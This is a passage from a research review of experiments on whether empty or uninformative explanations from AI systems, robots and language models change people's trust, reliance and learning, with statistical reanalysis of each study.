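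These percentages come from very few people. The classifier made no mistakes in many of the sets, so only 14 of the 30 people with faithful highlights could be misled, and four of them were. The counts were 1 of 23 for people without highlights and 2 of 17 for the third group. Papenmeier and colleagues report a significant difference between faithful highlights and none, but Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of 0.057. Papenmeier warns in the thesis that the samples are too small to detect differences reliably.

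The 76% classifier gives better evidence because it made three or four mistakes in each set. People followed its mistakes in 9% of their opportunities with faithful highlights and 8% with random ones or none. People who had made the same mistake as the classifier in the first round corrected it more often with random highlights than with none (19% of opportunities against 5% in the published paper, and 13% against 4% in the thesis). Few people had such an opportunity, so this is at most a hint that random highlights prompted some users to think again.

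### Why these users noticed

People could judge the highlights in both experiments because they could do the task. They knew which animal was in the photograph and where to look for the evidence, and which words in a tweet might offend a teenager. People who are guessing, as they were with the hotel reviews, can use any reassurance that the machine has good reasons, but they can't tell whether a highlighted word is one of them. A harder task may also make the quality of an explanation matter less. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues asked people to estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. People trusted the model more when it was more accurate, but human-like explanations did not generally raise trust compared with other explanations.

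The mismatch also has to be visible. A red box marks a particular place in a picture, and everyone can see whether the animal is there. "The algorithm calculated this" contains nothing that could clash with what the reader sees. Fluent text can hide a mismatch even when the subject is familiar. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a university thesis on classifying hate speech, found that people rated explanations written by GPT models above those of an older baseline. Participants could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and their trust when the classification was wrong stayed at 96% to 98% of its level when the classification was right. The subject was close to Papenmeier's, but four coloured words are easier to dismiss than a paragraph that argues for a wrong classification.

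Nourani and colleagues also asked the students after each photograph how well the highlighted area explained the answer, mainly to make sure that they examined it, and encouraged them to think aloud. This is close to the opposite of the mindlessness that Langer and colleagues wanted to study. Ordinary software does not ask its users to grade its explanations 40 times in a row, so the same highlights would probably lower trust less in daily use. But Papenmeier's participants did not have to rate the highlights as they went along, and highlighting random words still lowered their trust in the 76% classifier. They did have to think about the system at the end, when they answered questions about their understanding and trust.

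The experiments compared here differ in many ways, including what they measured. Lai and Tan's random highlights made people follow the classifier more often, while the drops in the cat and dog experiment and in Papenmeier's were in estimates and ratings. Random highlights had no clear effect on decisions in Papenmeier's data. Repeating the hotel review experiment with a question about the highlights after each review would show whether close inspection is enough to undo the effect of random words, or whether people also need to know the correct classification.

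## Uninformative messages from a robot guide, and bare verdicts on health claims

The students who marked down the cat and dog classifier had time to inspect every box, but people leaving a building in an emergency have only seconds. Experimenters can also record which way people go instead of asking what they think. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) did this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, using a simulated robot whose messages followed the wording of the requests at the copying machine.

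### A robot going one way and a crowd the other

Participants from the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk, moved through a virtual three-dimensional office on their own computers. A robot led them to a meeting room, but took them in a figure eight around some cubicles on the way. The researchers included this detour to show people that the robot could make mistakes, and in a pilot study 64% of people rated its guidance as bad.

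In the meeting room, participants answered two questions, and then the screen announced an emergency and a timer began to count down. A crowd of animated figures ran to the left, towards an exit that participants could not see. The robot waited at the door to lead participants to another exit on the right, which was equally far away. The program tracked participants' movements, and the researchers counted them as following the robot if they ended up in the corridor to its exit.

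The researchers tested four messages on 240 people, 60 for each, and dropped two people because of technical problems. Each message began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three of them added a reason. For comparison, the researchers used a silent robot from an earlier experiment in the same simulation, which Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, had run with a 40-second timer. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages:

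| What the robot displayed | Kind of message | Followed the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (earlier experiment) | Silent robot | 12% (7 of 59) |
| The request alone | No explanation | 22% (13 of 59) |
| "because I am a robot" | Placebic | 25% (15 of 60) |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | Assertion of authority | 32% (19 of 60) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | Informative | 44% (26 of 59) |

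The uninformative messages are the request alone and "because I am a robot", which everyone could already see. The abstract reports that explanations make people more likely to follow the robot "even if these messages are uninformative". The conclusion is more cautious, because neither message differed significantly from silence. Fisher's exact test on 7 of 59 and 15 of 60 gives a p-value of about 0.10. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the silent robot, so differences between the two rounds of recruitment could explain part of the gap.

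Silence is also the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of an empty reason, because the silent robot never asked anyone to follow it. The bare request alone came with a 10-point rise over silence. Compared with the bare request, as in the copier study, the empty reason had a presence effect of 3 points (95% confidence interval about −12 to +18).

The content effect was 19 points, with a p-value of about 0.035 on Fisher's test, but Nayyar and colleagues did not find the difference significant when they also separated people who followed the crowd from people who followed neither the robot nor the crowd. The informative message was not quite true, because the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. Participants could not check this, so the result shows that a relevant claim can persuade people to follow a robot that has just led them in circles, whether or not the claim is correct.

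In a second experiment with 120 people, Nayyar and colleagues used nearly the same message about the closest exit, and 42% followed the robot. A much longer message describing the emergency and how the robot could find an unblocked exit was no more persuasive, with 39% following the robot, and people who saw it took about 7 seconds longer to get out. That delay could be dangerous in a real fire.

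Participants' behavior also differed from their reports. In the first experiment, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 30% ended up on its route. Some participants may have started out following the robot and then joined the crowd.

### The same pattern as the big favours

For big favours at the copier, 24% of people agreed to the bare request, 24% when given an empty reason and 42% when given a genuine one. The equivalent figures here are 22%, 25% and 44%. According to the script theory, people pay attention to the content of a reason when a bad choice could hurt them, which could explain this pattern.

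The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the match suggests. Nayyar and colleagues did not run a low-stakes version, so nobody knows whether "because I am a robot" would have worked on a visitor looking for the cafeteria. Unlike "because I have to make copies", the sentence is also odd, since it asks people whether they would like to follow the robot *because* it is a robot, just after it has got lost. Some people may have read the message carefully and taken it as a reason to follow the crowd.

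### Whether a simulated emergency is a fair test of high stakes

The participants were in no danger. They earned $3 for taking part, and the worst outcome was to run out of time in a computer game. About 96% said they were motivated to leave the building, but they could easily have said so without being motivated. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) argue in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that participants must believe they are at risk and must value what they could lose. The researchers' own virtual maze offered a cash bonus for a quick exit in one version and simulated a threat to survival in the other.

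People in more realistic emergencies follow robots far more often. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a mock fire with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who did not know the study's purpose. A robot led them to a conference room, in some cases after going into the wrong room and circling twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all of them followed its directions.

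The closest simulated conditions are the ones without a crowd in Nayyar and Wagner's work. There, 60% of people followed a robot that had made a mistake when it led them to the exit, compared with 19% when it only pointed the way. Later work on physical robots also found high rates of following. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit.

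Simulations can match physical experiments more closely than this comparison implies. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preprint, repeated a physical evacuation study in virtual reality and found that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched the original. But Nayyar and colleagues' 2020 participants used an ordinary screen, not virtual reality. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), a review from the same laboratory, argues that findings from simulations need support from real-world experiments, and reports "mixed results" from the laboratory's attempts to confirm its own simulation findings.

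The 2020 experiment tests messages under mild time pressure and is a poor test of high stakes. It probably underestimates how many people would follow a robot in a fire, but that does not show whether it underestimates the effect of an empty reason. Nayyar and colleagues predict that this effect will be stronger under the duress of a real evacuation. The script theory seems to predict the opposite, although a frightened person may have no attention to spare. A physical experiment could settle this only if the robot were less persuasive to begin with, because when 95% of people already follow it, no message can raise the figure by more than 5 percentage points.

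The robot in the mock fire had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, an assertion of authority much like the third message in the 2020 experiment. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure. They may be right, but every volunteer saw the same robot, so the effect of the label is unknown. Other studies of robot authority have conflicting results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one experiment in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that had no authority.

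Changing the size of the request is a more practical way to vary the stakes than making people believe there is a fire. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a robot entered the room after participants thought the experiment was over and invited them to fill in a 300-question survey. The study varied the robot's height and measured compliance by how many questions people agreed to answer. A similar experiment could test whether the copier result holds for a robot by having it give no reason, an empty one or a real one, and ask some people for 5 answers and others for 300.

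### Verdicts on health claims

In *Right, No Matter Why*, a 2023 study of AI fact-checking, the stakes came from the subject rather than the setting. Three hundred people in the United States rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). The statements included claims that a shower sobers people up after drinking and that coughing can stop a heart attack. A supposed AI fact-checker then gave a verdict on each statement, and participants rated the statements again. The verdict was wrong for five of the ten.

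The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of advice. One group read only a verdict that the statement was likely to be true or false, based on the data collected by the system. A second group also read a bad explanation, which was vague, irrelevant or supported a different conclusion. A third group read the verdict with a plausible explanation. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue both for and against each statement, and showed people only the argument that matched the verdict.

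The table gives averages over the ten statements, calculated from the published figures for each:

| Advice | Moved towards the verdict | Range across statements | Changed sides | Average shift in rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict alone | 58% | 43–67% | 24% | 2.7 points |
| Verdict and bad explanation | 60% | 41–79% | 25% | 2.8 points |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 69% | 49–89% | 35% | 4.6 points |

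"Changed sides" means that someone who had believed a statement, or had no opinion, ended up disbelieving it, or the reverse.

A bad explanation added about 2 percentage points to the share of people who changed their rating, and a plausible one added another 9. The researchers conclude that getting any advice often has a bigger effect than the type of advice. This is true of the share who changed their rating, but less so of how far they moved it. The bare verdict shifted ratings by 2.7 points on average, and a plausible explanation added 2.0 more. The share counts a move from 3 to 4 the same as a move from 3 to 9, so it misses much of the effect of a persuasive explanation.

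The plausible explanations had a larger effect when the verdict was wrong. With them, the share of people who moved rose from 55% to 72% for wrong verdicts, but only from 60% to 66% for right ones. The wrong and right verdicts were about different statements, so this comparison is not controlled. Majority opinion showed a similar pattern. Before the advice, the average rating was on the correct side for three of the five statements that later got a wrong verdict. It stayed correct on all three after a bare verdict, became wrong on one after a bad explanation, and became wrong on all three after a plausible one.

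### Which bad explanations worked

Bad explanations had an average effect near zero, but the effect varied widely between claims. For the claim about showers, the bad explanation said that soda helps people sober up, and 41% of people moved towards the verdict, compared with 53% of those who saw the verdict alone. For the claim about coughing, the explanation was a single sentence saying that "recent research" supported it, and 79% moved, compared with 66%. This was the only one of the ten statements on which a bad explanation moved significantly more people than a bare verdict (p = 0.044), and one such result in ten tests is not surprising. But the text on type 1 diabetes, which cited "a new study", also raised the share by 11 points.

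Some of the bad explanations were irrelevant, and people may have marked the system down for them. Others made false claims about evidence, which would give anyone who trusts the source a reason to believe the verdict. Only the vague ones resemble a placebo. For example, the text on whether the menstrual cycles of women who live together synchronise said that more research was needed into the cause. It moved 58% of people, compared with 54% for the bare verdict.

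For the average over all ten statements, the data support a stronger claim than "no significant difference". If people's general readiness to move had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 90% confidence interval for the 2-point difference would run from about −4 to +8, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. This result applies to this mixture of texts and would not carry over to any one kind of text.

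The researchers report that 42% of the people who got the poor explanations complained about the quality of the advice, yet for each statement between 41% and 79% of the group moved towards the verdict. Self-reported trust correlated weakly to moderately with how far people moved, and the correlation was weaker when the explanations were plausible. The researchers suggest that people judge a plausible argument on its merits and rely on the system's reputation when the argument is missing or bad.

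### How much room a bare verdict leaves

A verdict strongly influences people even without an explanation. If a company compared people who saw a verdict with an explanation to people who saw nothing, it would credit the explanation with an effect that the verdict alone would have had. The researchers therefore recommend that all studies of advice from language models include a group that sees only the verdict.

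The design also leaves less room to detect an effect of explanations. After a bare verdict, 58% of people had already moved, so an explanation could add at most 42 percentage points. The actual limit is lower, because someone who had already rated a true statement 10 could not move further towards "true".

Part of the 58% may have nothing to do with the AI. No group rated the statements twice without advice, and people who rate something a second time often give a slightly different number. Random changes cannot explain all of the movement, because the average rating moved towards the verdict on all ten statements. But being asked again right after seeing a verdict may also have suggested to people that they should change their rating. No one got the same verdict from a doctor or an anonymous stranger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an AI's authority from the effect of any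 suggestion at all. The researchers cite work on numerical estimates in which even persistently bad advice still shifted people's answers a little.

The bare verdict also included the phrase "Based on the data collected by the system", which has the form of a reason but tells the reader almost nothing, much like the sentence on Wiski that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. All three groups saw this phrase, so comparing them cannot reveal any effect it had. A cleaner experiment would compare a group with no advice, a group that saw only "likely false", and a group that also saw the phrase about data.

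Adding an explanation can have little effect even when few people comply without one. In the evacuation simulation, 78% of people ignored the bare request, yet adding "because I am a robot" raised compliance by only 3 points. In the hotel review study, people already relied on the bare verdict to some extent, yet random highlights increased reliance by about 8 points. Following the robot meant leaving the crowd, while changing a health rating had no consequences for participants, and the researchers acknowledge that they had little incentive to be accurate. A person deciding whether to stop taking a medicine might demand more than a verdict.

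Genuine explanations can also add little to advice that people already have. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured *appropriate reliance*, the share of decisions in which people follow correct advice or override wrong advice. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised this share by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

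## Placebo explanations for chess, social security choices and energy forecasts

The evacuation and health-claim experiments measured whether people followed a machine's advice. Explanations can also teach people to decide well without the machine. In two experiments published in 2025, Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen of the University of Tulsa tested whether people rate explanations that teach them something more highly than ones that teach them nothing. In each experiment, a program explained the right answers during practice, and people then took a test alone.

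### Forks and pins

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* describes an experiment on two chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The researchers recruited people in the United States on Mechanical Turk, asked for basic knowledge of the rules, and showed everyone examples of both tactics. Participants then had up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles, each with a single correct sequence of two moves.

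When someone made a wrong move during practice, the program recommended the right one. The no-explanation group saw only the recommendation. The placebic group also read a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information because they already knew the program recommended only the best moves. For the same puzzle, the actionable group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", so they could look for a fork in the next puzzle. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation.

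They scored each puzzle by the number of moves a person made and the time taken:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

A person who finds the two right moves in 30 seconds scores 0.129, and one who takes 48 seconds scores 0.102. The formula also rewards quick guessing, since two wrong moves and two right ones in 6 seconds score 0.204. To remove guesses, the researchers dropped unfinished attempts, attempts longer than five minutes and attempts with more than ten mistakes. This hardly changed the practice data, but it removed 163 of the 371 test attempts.

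| | None | Placebic | Actionable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who attempted test puzzles | 29 | 31 | 37 |
| People left after the filter | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the test, the content effect was +0.027 (p = 0.024). Neither the presence effect (−0.008) nor the actionable group's lead over the no-explanation group was significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that actionable explanations beat placebic ones than that they beat no explanation.

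During practice, the placebic group scored higher than the no-explanation group (p = 0.024). The researchers suggest that the empty sentences gave people confidence in the program and in themselves, but that this confidence was no use to them once the help stopped. Another possible reason is that everything on the screen except the program's latest messages blurred for a moment whenever it gave an explanation. This may have made people look at the recommended move before they clicked again, whatever the explanation said.

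The test result is also less secure than its p-value suggests. The 208 remaining attempts came from 70 people, and the paper does not describe any adjustment for repeated attempts by the same person. If the analysis treated the attempts as independent, and 30% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people, correcting for this would raise the p-value for the content effect to about 0.10. The filter is also a concern because it selected attempts by what people did after seeing the explanations. It removed 43% to 44% of the attempts in each group, but 19% of the people in the placebic group and about 32% in the other two. People's ratings of their own chess skill did not correlate with their scores, which suggests that some of them did not take the ratings or the puzzles seriously.

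### When to claim a pension

For their other experiment, Shymanski and colleagues wanted a task that was equally new to nearly everyone, so they chose the decision of when to claim Social Security, the public pension in the United States. Retired people can start claiming at any age from 62 to 70. Each year of waiting raises the monthly payment, so waiting is the better choice only for people who live long enough.

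The researchers recruited 189 people through the research website Prolific and split them into three groups of 63. Participants saw tables listing invented people's age, lifespan, marital status and basic pension amount, and chose the age at which each person should claim Social Security. They had 7.5 minutes for ten practice scenarios and another 7.5 minutes for ten test scenarios, which required 18 choices. Each test choice earned a bonus, which shrank by a quarter for every year of error.

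After each practice answer, all three groups saw the best age and the size of their error, so even the no-explanation group could learn from examples. The other two groups also got a message, of which these are examples, partly paraphrased:

| Best choice | Placebic message | Actionable message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single person should claim at 70 | "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual" | The person has a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments |
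| Both spouses should claim at 62 | The best ages bring the couple the most money, and each spouse's pension amount, age and lifespan determine them | Both spouses have short lifespans and should file earlier to collect payments for more years |

This placebo is cleaner than the nutrition app's because it only repeated what everyone had just seen, that 70 was the best age. In the nutrition app, only the people who got an explanation were told that the salad was the best choice.

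The average errors, in years, were:

| Phase | None | Placebic | Actionable | Presence effect | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 | +0.13 | −0.41 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 | +0.18 | −0.53 |

In the test, the group given actionable explanations made smaller errors than the group given placebic ones (p = 0.0025), a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Its errors were also smaller than those of the no-explanation group, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.073). The actionable group earned larger bonuses than both the placebic group (p = 0.0075) and the no-explanation group (p = 0.036).

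Shymanski and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which few studies of empty explanations do. They found that the placebic and no-explanation groups' errors differed by less than half a year (p = 0.036) and their bonuses by less than a tenth of the maximum (p = 0.001). The half-year margin is generous, however, because the actionable explanations beat no explanation by only 0.35 years, which would also count as negligible by that standard.

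None of the groups learned the task well. Someone who set every slider to 66 could never be more than four years off, and would be one year off whenever the best age was 67. The actionable messages stated a simple rule about lifespans, and the tables gave the lifespans, but people who read those messages were still off by two and a half years on average. During practice, the actionable group was already 0.28 years ahead of the no-explanation group. Between practice and test, the three groups' average errors fell by similar amounts, between 0.31 years (placebic) and 0.43 years (actionable).

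### The claim that any explanation pleases people

In the abstract of the chess paper, the researchers write that most explanations will raise satisfaction "regardless of quality or correctness", and that their experiment demonstrates this. Their data do not support the claim. After the chess test, 96 people rated nine statements on a seven-point scale, three each about the practice phase, the program and the power of its explanations. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these topics (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). If anything, the group without explanations seemed the most satisfied. The researchers tested no incorrect explanations, so the experiment could not show whether correctness affects satisfaction.

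The researchers acknowledge this null result and suspect that the blurred screen annoyed people. That is possible, but judging by its description, the pension experiment had no blur, and its placebic group was also not significantly more satisfied with the practice phase than its no-explanation group (p = 0.61). The published p-values imply a presence effect of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.5. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people may have liked so many other features of the study that the messages added little.

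Earlier work also gave reasons to doubt the broad claim. Mohseni's survey mentions one study in which more complex explanations lowered users' satisfaction, and another in which extra explanation did not reliably improve expert translators' experience. Shymanski and colleagues themselves cite two experiments in which empty explanations improved people's opinions of a decision when they thought a human had made it, but not when they thought a machine had.

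These null results change how to read the researchers' other finding, that people were as satisfied with placebic explanations as with actionable ones. If neither kind satisfied people more than no explanation did, a simpler reading is that the ratings depended little on the explanations, rather than that empty explanations please people as much as good ones.

The evidence that the two kinds were equally satisfying is also weak. In the chess paper, the researchers counted this hypothesis as supported because the difference was not significant. With 32 and 35 people in the two groups, an equivalence test would need a margin of about 0.7 standard deviations to have a good chance of passing. The pension experiment did include equivalence tests, with a margin of half a point on the seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the program passed narrowly (p = 0.048). Satisfaction with the practice phase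 (p = 0.25) and the perceived power of the explanations (p = 0.42) failed, and both differences favored the actionable explanations.

### Ratings and test scores

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that ratings are an insensitive measure of how good explanations are. In the pension experiment, actionable explanations reduced test errors by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with placebic ones. They raised ratings of explanatory power by 0.30 standard deviations, satisfaction with practice by 0.23 and satisfaction with the program by 0.04. With effects of those sizes, a study would need about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between actionable and placebic explanations if it measured errors, and about 175 if it used ratings of explanatory power.

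A company that surveys a few dozen users about an explanation will therefore often find no difference between a good explanation and an empty one, and might keep whichever is cheaper to produce. Testing what users can do after reading an explanation would reveal more with fewer people, at least in tasks that have right answers.

The ratings were still related to how well people did. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice phase (r = −0.39) and rated the explanations as more powerful (r = −0.32), but they were hardly more satisfied with the program (r = −0.07). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people's ratings depended more on how well they had done than on which explanations they had read. The questions are partly responsible for this. One statement about satisfaction with practice was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", and people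 rated it after the screen had told them how far off each of their test answers was, so they could hardly have avoided using those results.

The order of the test and the survey may also explain why the empty messages did not raise satisfaction. In both Tulsa experiments, people took the test first. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Chromik and co-workers in which explanations made people overestimate how well they understood a system, and people lowered their ratings after a test of that understanding. The users of the nutrition app rated it without learning whether their choices were good. Most products resemble the nutrition app in this respect, so an empty explanation may please people more in daily use than it did in these experiments. Researchers could check this by giving half the participants the survey before the test.

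Neither experiment measured trust or reliance, though Shymanski and colleagues assume that trust is closely related to satisfaction. The program's advice was always right, so accepting it was never a mistake. Participants did not have the advice during the test, so they could not rely on it there.

The researchers still suggest placebic explanations for people who want only a quick check that the program is doing something sensible, such as a patient who wants to know that a recommended drug treats her illness but does not care about the chemistry. This is a good argument for short explanations, but a patient who did not already know what the drug was for would learn something from this one, so it would not be placebic. Neither experiment found that people wanted empty explanations. The researchers also mention a self-driving car that takes the same detour around roadworks every day and no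 longer needs to explain itself, but that example supports giving no explanation rather than a placebic one.

### Electricity forecasts with the wrong text

Lukassen and colleagues asked whether explanations make readers more accurate or only more confident. They used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of readers without technical training.

The explanations concerned a program that forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris. Its inputs were the household's use in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. A method called SHAP splits each forecast into a contribution from each input. For one week in November 2009, the explanation started from a baseline of 177 kWh. The week of the year added 24 kWh, while use six weeks earlier subtracted 13.5 and use in the previous week subtracted 11.8. The other six contributions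 almost cancelled out, so the forecast was 175 kWh, compared with actual use of 208 kWh.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned these figures into up to six bullet points for a lay reader. The same two models then acted as the readers. They guessed how far off each forecast was (under 5%, 5% to 15%, 15% to 30%, or more) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In every condition they saw the forecast, the inputs, the SHAP contributions and the program's average past error. One condition added nothing else, and another added the text written for that week. For the placebo, the researchers randomly shuffled the texts so that each week was paired with a text about a different week.

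There were 60 weeks and two readers, which makes 120 judgments without text. With text there were 240, because each reader saw texts by both writers:

| | No text | Placebo text | Genuine text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct guesses | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Mean confidence | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Ratings of 3 | 19% | 16% | 6% |
| Ratings of 4 | 81% | 78% | 93% |
| Ratings of 5 | 0% | 6% | 1% |

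Accuracy did not differ significantly among the conditions (p = 0.71). Lukassen and colleagues did not claim that the genuine and placebo texts were equivalent, because the probability of a negligible difference was only 43%, below their 95% threshold. The task was also poorly suited to detecting any benefit. The true error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always giving that answer would have been correct 48.3% of the time, slightly more often than the readers were in any condition. If the numbers didn't help the models beat a constant guess, a summary of the same numbers was unlikely to help them do so.

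The researchers analyzed confidence with a statistical model for ordered ratings, which estimates how much each condition multiplies the odds of a higher rating and accounts for similarity among judgments about the same week. Compared with no text, genuine text multiplied the odds by about 3 (p = 0.002) and placebo text by about 2 (p = 0.051). Genuine text multiplied the odds by about 1.5 relative to placebo text (p = 0.12). These p-values include a correction for making three comparisons. Without it, the p-value for placebo text versus no text would have been 0.025.

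Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The results suggest this but do not establish it, because the placebo's effect falls just short of statistical significance and the 95% interval for the effect of content runs from a slight reduction in the odds to multiplying them by about 2.6.

The distribution of ratings also suggests that the two kinds of text worked differently. Genuine text turned most of the 3s into 4s. Placebo text left nearly as many 3s as no text did, and raised the average mainly by adding some 5s. Only two of those 15 judgments were correct. The two readers also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence was 3.62 without text, 3.71 with placebo text and 3.90 with genuine text, so most of its increase came from content. GPT-4o's averages, in the same order, were 4.00, 4.09 and 4.00. The finding that the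 two texts had similar effects therefore comes from averaging one reader that responded to the content with another that did not.

An earlier experiment in the same paper compared genuine text with no text on the same weeks, with the same readers and the same question. Mean confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.62). Because the effect appeared in only one of two nearly identical comparisons, it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

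The shuffled texts also had content. Shymanski and colleagues argue that false explanations should not serve as a placebo, and a text about the wrong week is partly false, since its forecast and contributions may contradict the figures beside it. Other parts stay true for any week. The instructions asked the writers to explain how much confidence a reader could place in the forecast, and the sample text in the paper ends with the advice that the reader can reasonably trust it to within about 25 kWh. If the other texts contained similar advice, it remained after the shuffle, and the placebo would have raised confidence through a claim about reliability, not just the presence of words. Testing a placebo without that advice would show how much of the effect came from the claim.

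In their last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues found a clearer effect on accuracy, which was worse when readers saw text. They altered the past electricity figures so that winter weeks looked implausibly low and summer weeks implausibly high, then asked readers whether each forecast was reliable. Readers flagged 30% of the altered cases as unreliable without text, but only 15% with it (p = 0.0003). The text described the altered figures accurately and made them sound sensible. This experiment had no placebo condition, so it cannot show whether a text about another week would have been just as reassuring.

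### What language models can show about people

The energy study contains hundreds of judgments, but they all come from two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which each judged the same 60 weeks several times. This is too few models to generalize from, just as two people would be too few to represent the public. Nobody knows whether a third model's judgments would be closer to GPT-4o's or DeepSeek-R1's.

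The stand-ins also differ from people in how closely they attend to a reason, which is the behaviour that matters most here. Lukassen and colleagues told theirs to think carefully about each case and to work through six steps, one of which was to check whether each input's contribution made sense, but people often skim. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated with real people an experiment that had used GPT-4o in their place, and the results differed widely. One reason was that the real participants *satisficed*, settling for an answer that was good enough, and this is the habit that might let an empty explanation fool someone.

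Lukassen and colleagues discuss this limitation and call their results analogues of human behaviour. They think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text, but their experiments cannot test that. They also rely on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), which repeated a study of explanations with language models as the participants. They say the models reached the same broad conclusions as people but were less reliable at checking numbers, which is most of what guessing a forecast's error involves.

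*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants with language models. In the largest, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Models also tended to exaggerate the size of real effects. The false positives are the most worrying result for placebo research, because an empty explanation may have no effect on people, and a model that finds effects where people show none is badly suited to testing whether it does.

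Hullman and colleagues also warn that a model may have memorised the studies it is supposed to reproduce. The copier experiment is among the best-known in psychology, so a model's training data probably includes many retellings of it. If a researcher asked a model how people would respond to "because I have to make copies", the answer might repeat those retellings and their mistakes. The electricity task carries less of this risk because it is nothing like a request at a copier.

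Small choices by the researcher matter too. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites studies in which simulated answers changed with the character the model played, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the reply. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that newer models were no better than older ones at standing in for people. It advises researchers to ask whether the effort of setting up a simulation carefully would be better spent collecting human data.

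Before a human study, a team could still test its three conditions on a few language models to find a confusing question or a placebo sentence that reveals too much. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compares ratings by 14 models with those of people to see whether models could help designers assess early drafts of explanations.

Models are also the right participants when the claim is about models. If a company has GPT-4o review forecasts that another program has explained, it matters that a fluent text halved the share of corrupted inputs that the model readers caught, even if people would have responded differently.

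Hullman and colleagues favour *statistical calibration* for learning about people, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. In the simplest version, researchers run the experiment on both people and models, measure how far the models are off, and subtract that error from the result of a much larger simulation. If 200 people show a presence effect of 5 percentage points and models given the same cases show 12, the models overshoot by 7 points. If the larger simulation then gives 11 points, the corrected estimate is 4. The correction removes the models' bias, but the estimate is more precise than the human data alone only if the models' answers follow people's closely from case to case. Otherwise, researchers would still need to recruit more people to measure a small effect.

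## Random citations and unhelpful reasoning in answers from language models

Lukassen and colleagues used language models to read explanations, but most people encounter these models through the answers they write. A chatbot's answer often includes links to sources, a few paragraphs of reasons or the model's intermediate steps. Any of these can be uninformative. For example, a link may lead to an unrelated page, and the reasons may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

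### Links that belonged to other people's questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested irrelevant links on 303 people recruited through Prolific. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice through a website that displayed up to three sentences of each reply. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

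The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got valid ones and 87 got random ones. To find valid citations, the researchers searched Google for pages relevant to ChatGPT's finished answer. Random citations were pages found the same way for earlier participants' questions, so a person who asked about the moon might get a link about mortgages. Each citation appeared as a small number after the answer, and moving the mouse over it showed the web address.

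| Citations | Ratings | Average trust (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

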